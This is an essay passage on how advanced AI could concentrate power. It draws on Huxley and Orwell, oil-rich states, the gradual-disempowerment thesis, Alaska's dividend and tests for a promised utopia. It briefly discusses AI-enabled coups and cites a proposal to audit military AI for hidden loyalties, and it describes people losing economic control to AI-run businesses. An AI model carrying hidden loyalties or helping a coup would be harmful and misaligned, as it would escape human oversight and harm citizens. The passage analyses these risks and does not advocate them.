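A government depends most on its soldiers when it tries to crush a revolt. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) examined 323 campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent, and campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security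 forces changed sides. Armed machines would lack the family ties that can make soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that military AI refuse illegal orders and that outsiders check it for hidden loyalties.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Virtual worlds and pleasant drugs might still be cheap. People would then have something like soma, but without the food and housing that the World State guarantees or a Controller they could appeal to.

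*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people would still have votes and jobs for much of that time and could use them to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this sort of objection that the pressures reducing people's influence reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on opposing any limits. This explains how resistance could fail but gives no estimate of how likely that is.

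Countries rich in oil or minerals offer some evidence, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic.

Oil-producing countries have shared the income very differently. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the income in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea found large reserves in the 1990s under Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled since 1979. Its output per person rose to the level of some European countries, but most of its people stayed poor. The Gulf monarchies share oil income generously through government jobs but keep political power.

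These cases suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. That is encouraging for democracies that develop AI, as long as their institutions survive the transition. But even Obiang needs soldiers to protect him and foreigners to pump and buy his oil. A government that had machines for all of this would depend on other people less than any oil state does.

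### Why cheap sharing is not assured

The best reason for optimism is that generosity could become very cheap. Suppose an economy produces 100 today, and AI raises its output to 1,000. If the owners of the machines gave away a tenth of that, everyone else would share 100, as much as the whole society produces today. After another tenfold rise, the same gift would take only 1 per cent of output. Even owners who cared very little about other people might be willing to give up so small a share.

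But people often fail to do good things that would cost them little. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, but in 2024 they gave an average of 0.33 per cent. People are more likely to share when it costs them less, but they still have to want to.

The 100 might also buy less land than it used to, especially if the owners of the machines wanted land for data centres and power stations. Orwell's Party would lose nothing by sharing goods that it destroys anyway, but it refuses because it thinks that comfortable people would eventually remove it from power.

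Competition could also favour owners who share least. On Patel's podcast, Philip Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and so end up with most of the wealth. Suppose two owners start with 100 each and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives away half her income, so her wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. After fifty years the first has about 11,700 and the second about 1,150, so the second owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to less than a tenth.

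The people she supports would be doing well, since her annual gift would have grown more than elevenfold. But they would depend on someone with less and less influence over what happened next. Taxes could change this, provided the government could still make the richer owner pay.

The form in which people receive their share also matters. Alex Imas told Patel he worries that a universal basic income would leave people who can't earn a living at the mercy of whoever was in power. If people owned shares in companies instead, he said, they would have property rights rather than depend on a government payment. One problem is choosing the companies, since today's leading AI firms might fail and an unknown robotics company might take over. Trammell suggested that a government could use a broad tax to buy shares and distribute them. Imas also said that their economic models contain no politics,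 so they can't predict whether a government would do this or keep its word afterwards.

Alaska has tried something similar, paying nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil income. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 to save money. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the dividend, like other spending, needs approval every year. Voters then elected a governor who promised larger payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would have given. Alaskans have free elections and other sources of income, and people without either would be in a much weaker position if someone cut their payments.

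Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, but their value would depend on courts and governments enforcing ownership. Public ownership has a similar weakness. O'Neill and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and blames capitalism. Their paper proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. That would give more people a claim on the output, but its managers could still abuse their position unless the others could stop them.

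### Tests of a promised utopia

Anyone invited to live in a utopia could ask whether its members can leave, learn the truth about it, remove those in charge and reverse the arrangement. The table gives the answers for both novels.

| | World State | Oceania |
|---|---|---|
| Can people leave? | Only if the Controllers exile them | No, and the Party forbids contact with foreigners |
| Can they learn the truth? | No, apart from the Controllers and a few others | No, because the Party keeps rewriting the records |
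| Can they remove the rulers? | No | No |
| Can they reverse the arrangement? | Only for people not yet born | Perhaps, though the Party is destroying the evidence of any alternative |

Both societies fail, although the World State is far more pleasant. Its failure doesn't mean its citizens live badly, and Mond may even be right that they are better off. But if he is wrong, nobody else can find out and correct him.

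A government can meet each test in name only. In *We*, the whole population re-elects its ruler every year, and the vote is always unanimous. A right to leave is worth little to people who have nowhere to go or nothing to live on. Where people can really leave, whether they do is evidence of what they think of life there. About three million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built a wall to keep the rest in. Access to the truth may achieve little if people have learned not to look for it, as the students in Beijing mostly had until someone paid them to read the news.

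Changes to minds and bodies can be harder to reverse than changes to laws, which is a reason for more caution about them, especially if parents or officials choose them for children. A new government can abolish a tax within weeks, but it couldn't undo the brain damage of an adult Epsilon in *Brave New World*, who was deprived of oxygen as an embryo.

Citizens may still want some arrangements that are hard to reverse. A guaranteed income that any new government could cancel would offer little security, and free elections wouldn't last long if the winners could abolish the next one. The aim is to let citizens reverse their rulers' decisions while making it hard for rulers to revoke citizens' rights. Constitutions are meant to do this, but they work only if the people with weapons obey them. It is therefore safer to insist on the tests early, while rulers still need workers who can strike and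 soldiers who can refuse orders.

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, O'Brien tells Winston that the Party will rule for ever, but the novel's appendix describes Newspeak in the past tense and in ordinary English. The novelist Margaret Atwood takes this to mean that the Party eventually fell, although Orwell never explains how.
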